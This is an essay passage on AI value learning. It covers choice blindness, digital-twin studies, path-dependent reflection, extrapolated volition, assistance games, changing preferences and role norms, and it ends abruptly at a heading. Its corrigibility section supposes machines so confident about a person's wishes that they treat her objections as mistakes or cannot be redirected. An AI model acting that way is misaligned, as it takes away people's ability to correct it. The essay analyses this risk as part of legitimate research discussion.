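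People might be uncertain about bets and still be sure of their morals. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this with a trick questionnaire that asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with moral statements. Some rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible, and others rated issues then in the news. When participants turned the page, part of the sheet stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed altered versions of two statements, so their ratings of those two now expressed the opposite opinion. The researchers asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

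Participants missed most of the changes, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many gave clear arguments for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. The researchers call this choice blindness, and they first showed it in 2005 with photographs of faces, when people often explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Various teams have since repeated the effect with different materials, though the share of people who notice varies widely. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found that most participants noticed if an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen. People in such experiments may therefore have more access to their reasons than they use when a stranger questions them unexpectedly.

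An AI that inferred Ines's values from a few quick answers could easily mistake her response to a certain wording for a standard she lives by. Choice blindness also supports the idea that explaining an opinion can help create it. This is one reason to be careful with the interviews in which Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot left people clearer about what mattered to them.

People can have stable values even when their answers are inconsistent. If Ines cares about money only as a way to look after her family, she could give inconsistent prices for a strange bet all afternoon, having no idea how many dollars it is worth, and remain just as devoted to them. Agreeing with a sentence about harming the innocent also commits a person to little, even though the subject is serious, because the participants had to guess what the sentence covered and their answers had no consequences. Few of them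 would have defended the opposite opinion if it had required them to harm someone.

Noise in single answers can also hide a good deal of stability. Suppose a person's answers to any two questions about fairness correlate at only 0.3. If they answer $k$ such questions, the reliability of their total score is

$$\frac{0.3k}{1 + 0.3(k-1)},$$

which is about 0.81 for ten questions and 0.93 for thirty. What lasts is the tendency behind the answers, and each answer shows it only faintly. The rise from 0.3 to 0.93 assumes that the errors are independent. If all thirty questions push people in the same direction, asking more of them will only make the AI more confident in a mistake.

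Still, some large decisions may resemble the small ones. Raiffa may have had no stored answer when he had to weigh research against comfort, just as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students had none for their bets.

### Tests of an actual snapshot

Researchers have begun to test interviews as a cheaper snapshot of a person than a brain scan. Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model, asked it to answer survey questions as that person would, and compared its answers with the person's own.

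People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the researchers had the participants retake the survey two weeks later. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes, participants repeated their first answers about 81% of the time. The models matched the participants' first answers about 69% of the time. The headline figure of 85% is the second number divided by the first, so it means that the models did 85% as well as the participants themselves. Many readers mistake it for the share of answers that the models got right.

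Models given only basic facts such as a person's age, sex, race and politics scored about 71% on the same scale, so the interview added information about individuals. The models were less accurate at predicting people's behavior in economic games with real money, scoring about 66%. Those games are arguably closer than survey questions to the choices an AI would have to make for someone.

In 2025, Toubia and colleagues built similar models, which they call digital twins, from the answers of about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. The twins matched people's answers to other questions about 72% of the time, while the people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. In 19 new studies that the same group ran with the participants and their twins, the twins were about 75% accurate, but so were models given only the participants' demographic details. The correlation between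 a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2.

Accuracy can be high even when the correlation is low, because people agree about many things. If 90 people in 100 say that stealing is wrong, a program that always answers "wrong" will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about them. The correlation measures how well a model can tell people apart. That matters far more than accuracy to someone like Ines, who would not want an AI to give her the life that suits the average woman of her age. Adding detailed personal information did raise the correlation, so the twins had captured a little of what distinguishes one person from another.

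None of these studies tested the claim that Flint doubts. People can forget their answers within two weeks, but they are unlikely to acquire new aims in that time. Even if a model scored 100%, that would show only that an interview can capture a person's current attitudes, not what they will care about in thirty years.

The long-running panels would allow a harder test. Researchers could build a model from what a 20-year-old said in 2008 and score its forecast against what the same person said in 2020. To be useful, the model would have to beat two simple forecasts, one that the person has not changed and one that they have changed as people their age usually do. The researchers could then add a record of what happened to the person in between, such as a move, a marriage or a new job, and measure how much the model's forecast improved. A large improvement would suggest that important information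 about the person's later values was still outside the person in 2008. If the forecast improved little, the record of events may have been too crude, or the events may not have mattered much.

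## Whether reflection reaches the same values whatever the order of experience

A model that passed such a test could forecast the values Ines will probably have at 32. An extrapolation scheme needs the values she would have after reflection that she will never do, and somebody has to choose what she would read during it, whom she would meet and in what order. If every reasonable course of reflection would lead her to the same values, these choices hardly matter, and a scan that captures how she responds to events is almost as good as one that contains her final values. Otherwise, whoever makes these choices partly determines which values the scheme arrives at.

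A process is path dependent if its end point depends on the order of the steps. For example, order matters when putting on shoes and socks, but not when putting on a hat and gloves.

### Two events in opposite orders

Suppose again that Ines, at 20, has never had to choose between fairness and loyalty. She then has two experiences. In the court office where she works, a clerk hides a friend's mistake, and an innocent man spends a month in prison as a result. Her landlord also wrongly accuses her of theft, and only one friend stands by her.

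A score can measure which value she puts first, with positive numbers for fairness and negative numbers for loyalty. She starts at 0. From there, the clerk's behaviour would move her 2 points towards fairness, and her friend's would move her 2 points towards loyalty. But an event that goes against her current leaning moves her only 1 point, because she interprets it in light of what she learned before.

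| Order of events | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, then friend | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Friend, then clerk | 0 | −2 | −1 |

If the clerk comes first, Ines is grateful to her friend but suspects that someone so loyal would also cover up for the guilty. If the friend comes first, she thinks the clerk abused something precious. Both versions of her end up knowing the same facts about the same two events, yet one puts fairness first and the other loyalty. If $F$ now gives her state after a single event, $c$ is the clerk's behaviour and $f$ is the friend's, then

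$$F(F(s_{20}, c), f) \neq F(F(s_{20}, f), c).$$

The order matters only because the later event's effect depends on the state the earlier one left her in. If each event moved her 2 points whatever her leaning, she would finish at 0 either way. For a careful reasoner, the order of evidence about ordinary facts makes no difference either. Suppose the odds that the clerk is guilty start even, one clue multiplies them by 4, and another, independent clue halves them. The odds end at 2 to 1 whichever clue comes first.

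More experience would not necessarily make the two versions of Ines agree. If each went through similar events again in her own order, they would finish at +2 and −2. An AI could treat the weaker effect of the later event as a bias and try to remove it, but the Ines who met the clerk first thinks she was right to become wary of loyalty, and the other thinks she was right to treasure it. The scoring rule is invented, and the two might converge under a different one. The example shows only that two people can start with the same values, have the same experiences in a different order, get every fact right and still disagree.

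### Advisers who have lived every life

Some philosophers have tried to define what is good for a person as what that person would want if they knew enough. Part of the appeal, according to Loeb (1995) in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, is that if a person's good depends on their own motives, it is easy to see why they should take an interest in it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that such accounts cannot simply equate a person's good with what they want, because people want drugs whose harmful effects they don't know about. The accounts therefore require the person to know the facts, be able to understand them, have experienced the lives open to them, and reason well about how to get what they want.

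Someone who met all these conditions might have little in common with the original person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard problem shows little about what would be good for the labourer. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked what the fully informed self would want the actual person to want. A version of Ines who had learned to appreciate fine wine might buy it for herself, but wouldn't advise Ines at 20 to spend her wages on it.

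If an adviser could take in every possible experience and weigh them all evenly, nobody would need to choose an order. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. One version he criticizes has the adviser live the possible lives one after another. If she had already lived as a celebrated judge, she would come to the village school with memories that Ines the teacher never had, and would not find out what the school is like for someone without them. Erasing her memory after each life would avoid this, but she would need the memories back to compare the lives, and she would then see them all from a point of view that belongs to none of those lives.

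Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how anyone can compare the loves and pains they would have as the different people they might become. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts this with choosing an ice cream. Someone's tastes will be the same whether they eat the liquorice or the peach, but a person who chooses between a life of close attention to others and a life of resolute insensitivity is choosing which feelings to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so chameleon-like that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

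Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. He adds that the argument doesn't apply to accounts that require only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having. This is a fair defense of the philosophical accounts, but it is less useful to someone designing an AI. A person with limited knowledge has still had only some experiences, in a particular order, so somebody has to choose which experiences and what order. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), thinks the limits that these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

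A designer might avoid relying on a single adviser by simulating one version of Ines for each possible life and collecting their reports. Someone would then have to compare the reports, and if that were Ines at 20, her verdict might depend on which one she read first.

### When full information leaves the question open

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) discusses the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of them would value it. This had been roughly his best guess about what makes things valuable, but he doubts that each person has only one idealised version. He contrasts people with a robot whose programmers wrote its goal, making paperclips, in a particular place in its software. They could make the robot far more intelligent and check that this goal stayed the same. But human beliefs, habits and values are so entangled that nobody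 can hold the values fixed while improving the rest.

One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If she reads the book as part of her reflection, she will end up thinking that it opened her eyes. If she doesn't, she will go on thinking of it as a kind of brainwashing. Carlsmith considers a test that would count persuasion as brainwashing if the same method could have convinced her of anything. This would rule out hypnosis, but it would also rule out becoming attached to whichever town one happens to grow up in, which few would call brainwashing. The test also misses the novel, which may work only because of what it says.

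The test that separated Ines's teaching from her gambling was whether the change depended on what the newly valued thing is like. That test helps more here, but not enough. The egoist may have noticed something true about how tiring it is to live for others, and the altruist has noticed something true about how much other people's lives matter to them. Both are responding to real features of the world, but they disagree about how much each feature should count.

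Knowing every fact might not settle this, because on the view Carlsmith is examining, facts can't determine what a person should want for its own sake. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being can't explain the appeal except to say that it is a little like happiness, and it warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it sees something he is missing or has gone badly astray.

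### Agreement that weakens with distance

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition acts on what people would agree about after much more thought. In the short post *CEV*, Stuart Armstrong argues that more extrapolation makes agreement harder. Someone who knows only that one neighbour is a Marxist and another a fundamentalist Christian can't guess which is more polite. They can better predict how each votes, and better still what each would do with complete power over the universe. The world one neighbour would create with that power may be terrible to the other.

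The same can happen inside one person. On most days the fair thing for Ines to do is also the loyal thing, and she can go for years without ranking fairness and loyalty. If an AI asked her to redesign every court and every family, the two would conflict constantly.

Armstrong would rather find out what people agree on now and then extrapolate from that, so the order of the AI's own operations affects the result. His suggestion would at least start from agreement that already exists, but an agreed principle can also develop in several directions. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that some concepts have one natural successor in new circumstances and others have several. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels. He thinks a relatively straight line leads from the statement that "all men are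 created equal" to votes for women, although the people who wrote it didn't intend that. He may be right, but a line that leads to our own opinions will look straighter to us than the lines people didn't follow.

One reader replied to Armstrong's post that the AI should mostly ignore people's grand ideals, except where they would apply in concrete situations that people had lived through. This would probably remove some of the disagreement, and Armstrong himself suspects that people might hate living in their own paradise. But after ten years in any such world, people would judge it partly by habits they had formed there, so which world they tried first could again affect which values they ended up with.

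### Reasons to expect a single end point

People may have enough in common to reach similar values through reflection, even after different experiences. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a pattern of cells on a grid would eventually die out. It concludes that there is nothing a person "really" wants independent of their circumstances. A commenter replied that the scientist probably likes puzzles or wants status, and may have the same fundamental priorities as the hunter-gatherer. Such shared priorities are plausible but vague. If an AI had only the information that both people want status, it could not determine whether to improve hunting or computers.

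Correcting mistakes should bring people closer as well. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, accepts that much moral disagreement is like this. The essay is about whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it. This requires more than Ines's reflection having a single end point, since that end point could be wrong, but most of the arguments apply to her too.

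Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think present agreement is good evidence of future agreement. People with very different outlooks value health and wealth, partly because these help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both vote for a hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might design lives of undifferentiated bliss, in which people had hardly any wants left to satisfy. People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

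The essay also compares moral reflection to walking. People who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still near one another, whatever directions they take, but this is little reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles. If two walkers' directions differ by 10 degrees, they are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres and about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison shows why present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement. But it gives no independent reason to expect divergence, because it assumes that the walkers have no common destination, such as a mountain, that would bring them together.

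Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, would give reflection a common endpoint if reflection could detect those truths. Suppose each year of reflection halved the distance between Ines's values and the correct ones. Two versions of her who began 2 points apart, on opposite sides of the truth, would be about 0.002 points apart after ten years, and the order of their early experiences would hardly matter. But realism alone doesn't imply that reflection converges. In a reply to a reader, Carlsmith distinguishes a realism on which idealised people always converge on the truth from one on which they may not. If the second is right, careful reflection could lead some people permanently away from the correct values.

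The spread of democracy and the end of legal slavery, which many people see as signs that societies are already approaching the truth, are much weaker evidence for this than they seem. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer other explanations, though these don't refute the optimistic view. Modern values may owe a good deal to who won particular wars, or may suit industrial economies or make trade easier. We would also tend to regard a trend towards our own values as progress whatever those values were. Where there was real progress, it often happened because mistreated groups protested and organised, which chickens in factory farms can't do.

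Advanced AI could test for convergence more directly by simulating many courses of reflection. Forethought expects that each person could one day run billions, with different starting points and methods, though it doubts that they would all agree. Wide disagreement between simulations of Ines would be strong evidence of path dependence, at least in the model. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because every simulation might share a flaw in the model of her brain or, as Carlsmith suggests, she might accept the same seductive but mistaken idea on every path.

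There are good reasons to expect many courses of reflection to lead to the conclusion that Ines should not suffer pointlessly or base her life on false beliefs. There are much weaker reasons to expect them to lead to the same conclusion about how she should rank fairness and loyalty, or whether she should have children.

### Acting only where the paths agree

An AI could simulate many courses of reflection and act only on the conclusions they share. Carlsmith thinks this could rule out many options. For example, he expects hardly any of his idealised selves to want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can conclude, without knowing which of them to trust, that devoting his life to it would be a mistake. Both versions of Ines in the table would likewise want her to be healthy and the innocent man to be free.

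The rule depends heavily on which courses the AI includes. If it includes brainwashing, almost nothing will have unanimous support. But leaving out the egoist novel means someone has judged it to be brainwashing too. Strict unanimity is also easily broken. If the AI simulates 100 reasonable courses, and each has an independent 1% chance of producing an Ines who objects to some plan, the chance that all 100 accept the plan is only about 37%. The designers could settle for 90% agreement, but the simulations give them no reason to prefer 90% to 80%.

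Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a further limit. People with different ideals could agree to cure easily treated diseases, then to end extreme poverty, and so on until they reach a fork where one group's best future rules out the other's. The AI could wait at the fork, but sometimes waiting decides the outcome. If Ines's friend has done something wrong and the time limit for reporting it runs out on Friday, doing nothing until the versions of Ines agree amounts to siding with the one who puts loyalty first.

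### Averaging over paths

Averaging always gives an answer, but the answer depends on which courses the designers include. If half the courses begin with the clerk and half with the friend, Ines's average score is 0, which means that she ranks the two values equally, although neither version of her does. If the designers happen to include three courses beginning with the clerk for every one beginning with the friend, the average becomes +0.5, and fairness ranks first only because of the sample they chose.

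Some choices also have no sensible midpoint. One version of Ines would report her friend, and the other would protect the friend. An AI that compromised by dropping a vague hint might end the friendship without correcting the wrong.

The versions could instead vote, bargain or draw lots. Carlsmith notes that they would then need a way to choose a voting procedure, and that telling a divided group to vote on it by the best procedure doesn't help. He is right that they might still agree to reject a procedure under which everyone loses badly, and bargaining would let each version give way on what it cares about least. But bargaining treats the versions as separate parties with claims on Ines's life, and the designers would still have to decide which versions to include.

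### Letting the person choose the path

It seems more respectful to let Ines at 20 choose how to reflect. She might want the AI to trust versions of her who had read widely and argued with people they disagreed with, and ignore versions who had joined a cult. Rosati objects to full-information accounts partly because they identify a person with her present motives, even though her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that her ideals can count among her motives. If so, the scan would include her ideals, and the AI could use them to select a path.

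But Ines may not have a settled view about how to reflect. Carlsmith imagines someone whose choice of procedure depends on the weather, what he had for breakfast and which books he has read. If an AI asked him which choice best represents him, his answer might also depend on the weather. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* raises a similar problem about using a person's preferences to decide between two lives. If those preferences differ from one life to the other, someone has to decide which ones to use.

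Even a clear choice by Ines could be mistaken. She might pick a course of reflection and then learn that it would make her indifferent to her father. Most people would take this as a reason to reconsider, but an AI that treated her first choice as final would carry on. An AI could allow for such mistakes by asking which course she would choose after more reflection, but it would first have to choose a course for that reflection. Asking each idealised version whether it approves of the course that produced it doesn't help, since the egoist would approve of the novel and a cult member of the cult. Carlsmith concludes that this kind of approval, which he calls "self-ratification", is too easy to obtain.

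Designers could stop the regress at some point, for instance by accepting whatever ten copies of Ines conclude after a thousand years of discussion. Carlsmith sees no reason to stop there rather than at a hundred copies or a billion years. But he is discussing what could *define* a person's values, and an AI needs only a procedure that does better than the alternatives, just as people rely on doctors even though a better doctor is possible.

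One of Carlsmith's readers suggested reflecting in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. Ines could first ask what she would think after a good night's sleep, and let the rested Ines decide whom to consult next. Carlsmith thought this reasonable, and it avoids trusting a remote version of Ines merely because that version approves of itself. But Ines could approve every step whether she met the clerk first or her friend first, so her approval can show that a path is acceptable to her while she is on it, but not that it is better than the other path. The reader granted that even the simplest steps involve value judgements, and that the method becomes less useful once it has dealt with the most obvious problems.

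Shemmer proposes a condition that could limit how far such a chain takes her. He describes a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence allows but doesn't require. The convert wants the original person to convert too, but that person has no good reason to. Shemmer holds that an informed self should give only advice it could justify, at least in principle, to the actual person or to someone that person reasonably trusts. An AI that followed this rule would ignore the convert, and probably the galaxy-sized brain, unless the brain could explain its patterns of light to someone. It would also ignore changes like parenthood if nobody could explain their value in advance, though Ines could then listen to parents she trusts.

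Carlsmith ends by giving up the search for a version of himself whose values he must accept. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, however it came about, because what he would value under certain conditions is only another fact for him to respond to. On this view idealised selves are advisers, and a person partly creates their values by deciding which advisers to listen to. If Ines at 20 hasn't yet made that decision, it isn't in the scan. An AI could simulate her making it, but the result might depend on which day it simulated.

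## Value learning that continues as intentions change

An AI that kept learning from Ines would not have to simulate her choice of advisers, because it could wait to see whom she listened to. Researchers have proposed several designs in which a machine keeps revising its estimate of what a person wants while it helps them. None of these designs depends on a single scan, but each treats something else as fixed that may also change.

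### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a machine and a person both try to maximize the person's reward function, which only the person knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the best-known version. It is designed to avoid a flaw in the simplest use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot adopts the reward function it learns from a person. If such a robot learned from someone's mornings that they want coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself. The robot in an assistance game always has the same objective, to get the person as much reward as possible, and it learns what the person finds rewarding.

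Chance first determines the state of the world and a parameter, $\theta$, which encodes what the person wants. The person observes $\theta$. The machine doesn't, but it knows how likely each value was. At every step, the person and the machine see the state of the world and each choose an action. Their actions produce a new state and a reward that counts for both of them, and each sees what the other did. The machine treats the person's action, $a$, as evidence and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

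$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

If Ines is four times as likely to reach for the flour when she wants to bake as when she wants to make soup, then the machine multiplies its odds of baking over soup by four when it sees her reach for it. The machine acts on its new beliefs, and the next step begins.

Since the person knows that the machine is learning, they may do something slightly worse now to teach it. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumed they were working alone would learn from this only that $\theta$ is below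 one half. If it had thought every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, its estimate would fall to 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 but lead the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The player could have any of more than $10^{400}$ houses in mind. A simulated player working alone took about 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the player took 158 actions, and together they completed about 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant could also learn from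 corrections. When it had built the walls too tall and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

The game picks a house at the start of each session and scores every block against it. If a player decided halfway through to build a tower instead, the game would deduct points.

### Fixed and changing preferences

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reward parameters "static". A machine that is uncertain about a static parameter can treat everything the person does, early or late, as evidence about the same fact. If the parameter can change, the person's old choices show what they used to want and may mislead the machine about what they want now.

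Suppose Ines picks option A three times and then option B three times, and each choice matches her current preference 80% of the time. If she preferred A throughout, the probability of this sequence is $0.8^3 \times 0.2^3 \approx 0.0041$, and it is the same if she preferred B throughout. If she preferred A for the first three choices and B for the last three, the probability is $0.8^6 \approx 0.262$, which is 64 times as high. A fixed preference could still be the more probable explanation if a change at exactly that point was unlikely to begin with. If the change had a prior probability of 1% and a fixed preference had the other 99%, the odds would be 99 to 64 in favor of a fixed preference.

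The table shows how confident two machines would be, after each choice, that Ines currently prefers A. Both start at 50%.

| Her choice | Machine that assumes a fixed preference | Machine that allows a 10% chance of change between choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
| A | 94% | 92% |
| A | 98% | 95% |
| B | 94% | 61% |
| B | 80% | 26% |
| B | 50% | 10% |

The first machine ends up giving A and B equal probability, while the second gives a 90% probability that Ines now prefers B. The first machine would adapt even more slowly after a longer history. If Ines had picked A 30 times before changing her mind, she would have to pick B 30 times to bring the probabilities back to equal.

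But allowing for change has drawbacks. If Ines absent-mindedly picked B on the fourth occasion while still preferring A, the second machine's confidence in A would fall from 95% to 61%. Its confidence would also never rise above about 96%, however many times in a row she picked A. If it needed 99% before doing something irreversible, it would have to get better evidence, probably by asking her. This is slower, but that much doubt is correct for someone who changes her mind one time in ten.

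The designers still have to choose the 10%. In the German panels, people's values changed more before about age 40 than after, so a rate that suited Ines at 20 would probably be too high at 50. A rate that suited her taste in lunch would be far too high for her wish to have children. The second machine is also built on the assumption that she wants either A or B. If the designers had listed the careers that Ines might want at 20, they might not have included running a village school.

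Engineers have run into the same problem. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of systems that adapt to a record of recent events, reports that behaviour that was best before a change in reward can become "actively misleading" afterwards. In the simulated world of *ColorGrid* (2025), an assistant must follow a partner whose hidden goal changes. A standard training method that does well on other cooperative tasks failed there.

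Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, had more success with a robot that helps someone cook. The robot keeps track of several subsets of the person's past actions, any of which might belong to the current recipe. When none of these subsets fits a recipe it knows, the robot infers that the person has switched recipes. It then looks for earlier actions that could also belong to the new dish, since chopped vegetables can go in a stew as well as a salad. The robot does the steps that many recipes share and leaves the person to do the ones that reveal what they are making.

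In simulations covering all 870 ways of switching between 30 recipes, this robot identified the new goal faster than the methods the researchers compared it with. In a physical test, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and changed to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, while the main rival method had difficulty until the last step. A single test with a member of the team is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in ordinary kitchens. The robot needs two to five seconds to choose each action, and someone has to give it the list of recipes in advance, so it could not recognise a dish the cook had just invented.

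In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues allow the preference to change in every round. The person sees the current preference and acts, and the machine responds to the action without seeing the preference. The researchers give both of them learning methods whose average reward over many rounds approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of rules could have earned. If a conjecture that most computer scientists believe is true, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

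Their proof assumes that the whole sequence of preferences exists before play begins. Ines's wishes could change every day, but nothing she and the machine did could affect how they changed. Flint, by contrast, says each prototype of his wind monitor changed what he wanted. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without this assumption. Suppose the person has three possible preferences but only two signals, and the machine has to guess the preference. An opponent who knows the history can choose preferences so that the machine guesses right no more than half the time on average, although some fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The average gap stays at least one sixth per round, however long play continues.

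This is a worst case. Nobody is choosing Ines's preferences to confuse her AI, and if her wishes respond to events in a regular way, they may be easier to follow than wishes that change at random. Still, the guarantee does not cover aims that develop through the collaboration.

The mathematics of assistance games allows $\theta$ to be more abstract. Ines's current preference would become part of the changing state of the world, and $\theta$ would include the rule by which experience changes that preference, much like her response function. But because the machine tries to maximise a total over time, $\theta$ would also have to specify how much weight her wishes at 20 get relative to her wishes at 50, and Ines may have no settled view about that.

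### Leaving people able to correct the machine

A corrigible system leaves people able to correct or redirect it. Assistance games make a machine somewhat corrigible. If the machine is unsure what Ines wants, her objection is evidence that it is doing the wrong thing, which gives it a reason to stop. This reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident about what she wants. A machine that assumed her preference was fixed and had watched her choose the law for years might treat her first objections as mistakes.

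A machine can be too confident from the start for a person to redirect it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes with blocks. The first shape requires the next block to go at the side. The second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it only a 25% chance. If the robot assumes that the person builds as though alone, it expects a block at the side every time under the first shape and half the time under the second. Seeing one there doubles the odds of the first shape from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of 40%. The second shape is still more likely, so the robot completes it by putting the last block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have completed the second shape by adding one at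 the side, so no move by the person could have led it to build the first.

To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the person acts partly in order to be understood. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side points clearly to the first. They prove that in games where both players can work out the same matching of actions to goals, this assumption lets the robot identify the goal in one step, whatever it believed at first. Other researchers had worried that such a robot would misread people who weren't trying to send a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it is at least easier to steer. But their proof concerns a person whose goal stays the same, so it shows how someone can correct the robot's mistake but doesn't show how the robot would handle a change of mind.

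Flint thinks that research on corrigibility relies on an unstated premise that people can slowly, and with many detours, bring their intentions into line with what is actually good. If they can, then corrigibility is good because an AI that remains aligned with people's intentions as they change will come to be aligned with what is good. Flint doesn't claim that the premise is true.

The case for corrigibility doesn't seem to need Flint's premise that people's aims tend to improve. Even if Ines's aims never changed, the AI might misunderstand them or contain a programming error, and she would want to be able to stop it. The premise matters more to whether people should stay in charge of an AI that already understands them perfectly. If it is true, their power to redirect the AI has lasting value. Otherwise, Ines would keep control of her AI with no assurance that she would use it well, and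 could, for example, tell it at 40 to place her bets.

Corrigibility also takes time and attention, because Ines has to notice what the AI is doing, understand it and object before the effects become permanent. If the AI makes thousands of decisions a day on her behalf, waiting for her to review each one would lose much of the speed that made it useful. If it asks about a few and goes ahead with the rest, she can correct only the decisions she hears about.

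### Working out aims together

Flint wants machines to do more than wait for corrections. One of his readers described a progression from ordinary software, where people specify what the machine should do, through reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games. In the next stage, the person and the machine would work out together what the person wants.

Flint thinks that assistance games, as formulated so far, still assume that the person has a fixed intention, which they communicate to the machine. He suggests picturing the person and the machine as a single system. The engineer's job would be to build a machine that, together with the person, forms a system that tends to move towards a desirable state.

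Suppose Ines, at 31, has covered one class and can't say whether she would like to be a teacher. A machine playing an assistance game would try to find out which answer was already true. Flint's machine would not assume that she already had an answer, and might arrange for her to take an older class for a week, ask her afterwards what had surprised her, and introduce her to someone who had left teaching.

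The main drawback is that designers have no clear target to test the machine against. Laidlaw and colleagues could compare each block with the house the player had in mind, but Ines has nothing comparable in mind. Researchers could check whether people still endorsed their new aims a year after they stopped using the machine, or whether they could explain the change to someone who shared their old ones. They could also give similar people different machines to see how far their aims depended on the machine. These tests would take years, though, and a machine that was merely good at persuasion might pass the first two.

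It is also unclear what helping someone means if they have no settled goal. In another exchange, a reader argued that people can help something only if they see it as pursuing a goal. Flint replied that it seems easy to help a tree by watering it, cleaning parasites off its bark and cutting away dead branches, and he doubted that a tree has goals. The reader answered that trees regularly take in water and produce fruit, so helping a tree means making it more successful at this. The reader seems right that a gardener needs some idea of what it means for a tree to do well, but the gardener doesn't need to know what shape the tree will grow into. A machine might similarly help Ines without knowing what she will come to want. This would be harder, though, because people disagree much more about what it means for a person to do well than about what it means for a tree.

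### Norms suited to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing preferences as the target of alignment. Preferences vary with time and context, so it is unclear what alignment with a person's preferences means once they have changed. The paper also questions whether a reward function can capture even one person's values, because people don't always weigh their values on a single scale. It would therefore keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh them that way. For other tasks, it proposes that an AI meet standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in them has negotiated and agreed on. A system with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

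People already rely on roles in this way. Ines's solicitor doesn't need to know what Ines will want at 50. A good solicitor explains what a contract would commit her to, checks with her again if her instructions change, and refuses to help her cheat her brother. An AI that met similar standards could serve her without having to predict her aims. When she gave up the law, it would check that she meant it and then help her with the new plan.

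To be a good assistant, the AI would still have to learn what Ines wants. But a wrong guess would probably do less harm, because the norms would limit how the AI could act on it. Norms can also conflict. If Ines asks for help gambling, one norm requires the assistant to follow her instructions and another requires it to protect her from ruin. Whoever wrote the norms has to rank these, and the ranking might suit most people but not Ines.

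This design depends on institutions that also change. In the early 1960s, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, and by the late 1970s nearly all preferred to tell them. A medical AI that followed the earlier norm would have kept hiding diagnoses until somebody revised its instructions. Negotiating new norms takes time, and the people a norm harms may have little say in the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems with different norms instead of one powerful system aligned with everyone's combined preferences. This would at least limit the reach of any one outdated norm.

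### Models of moral change

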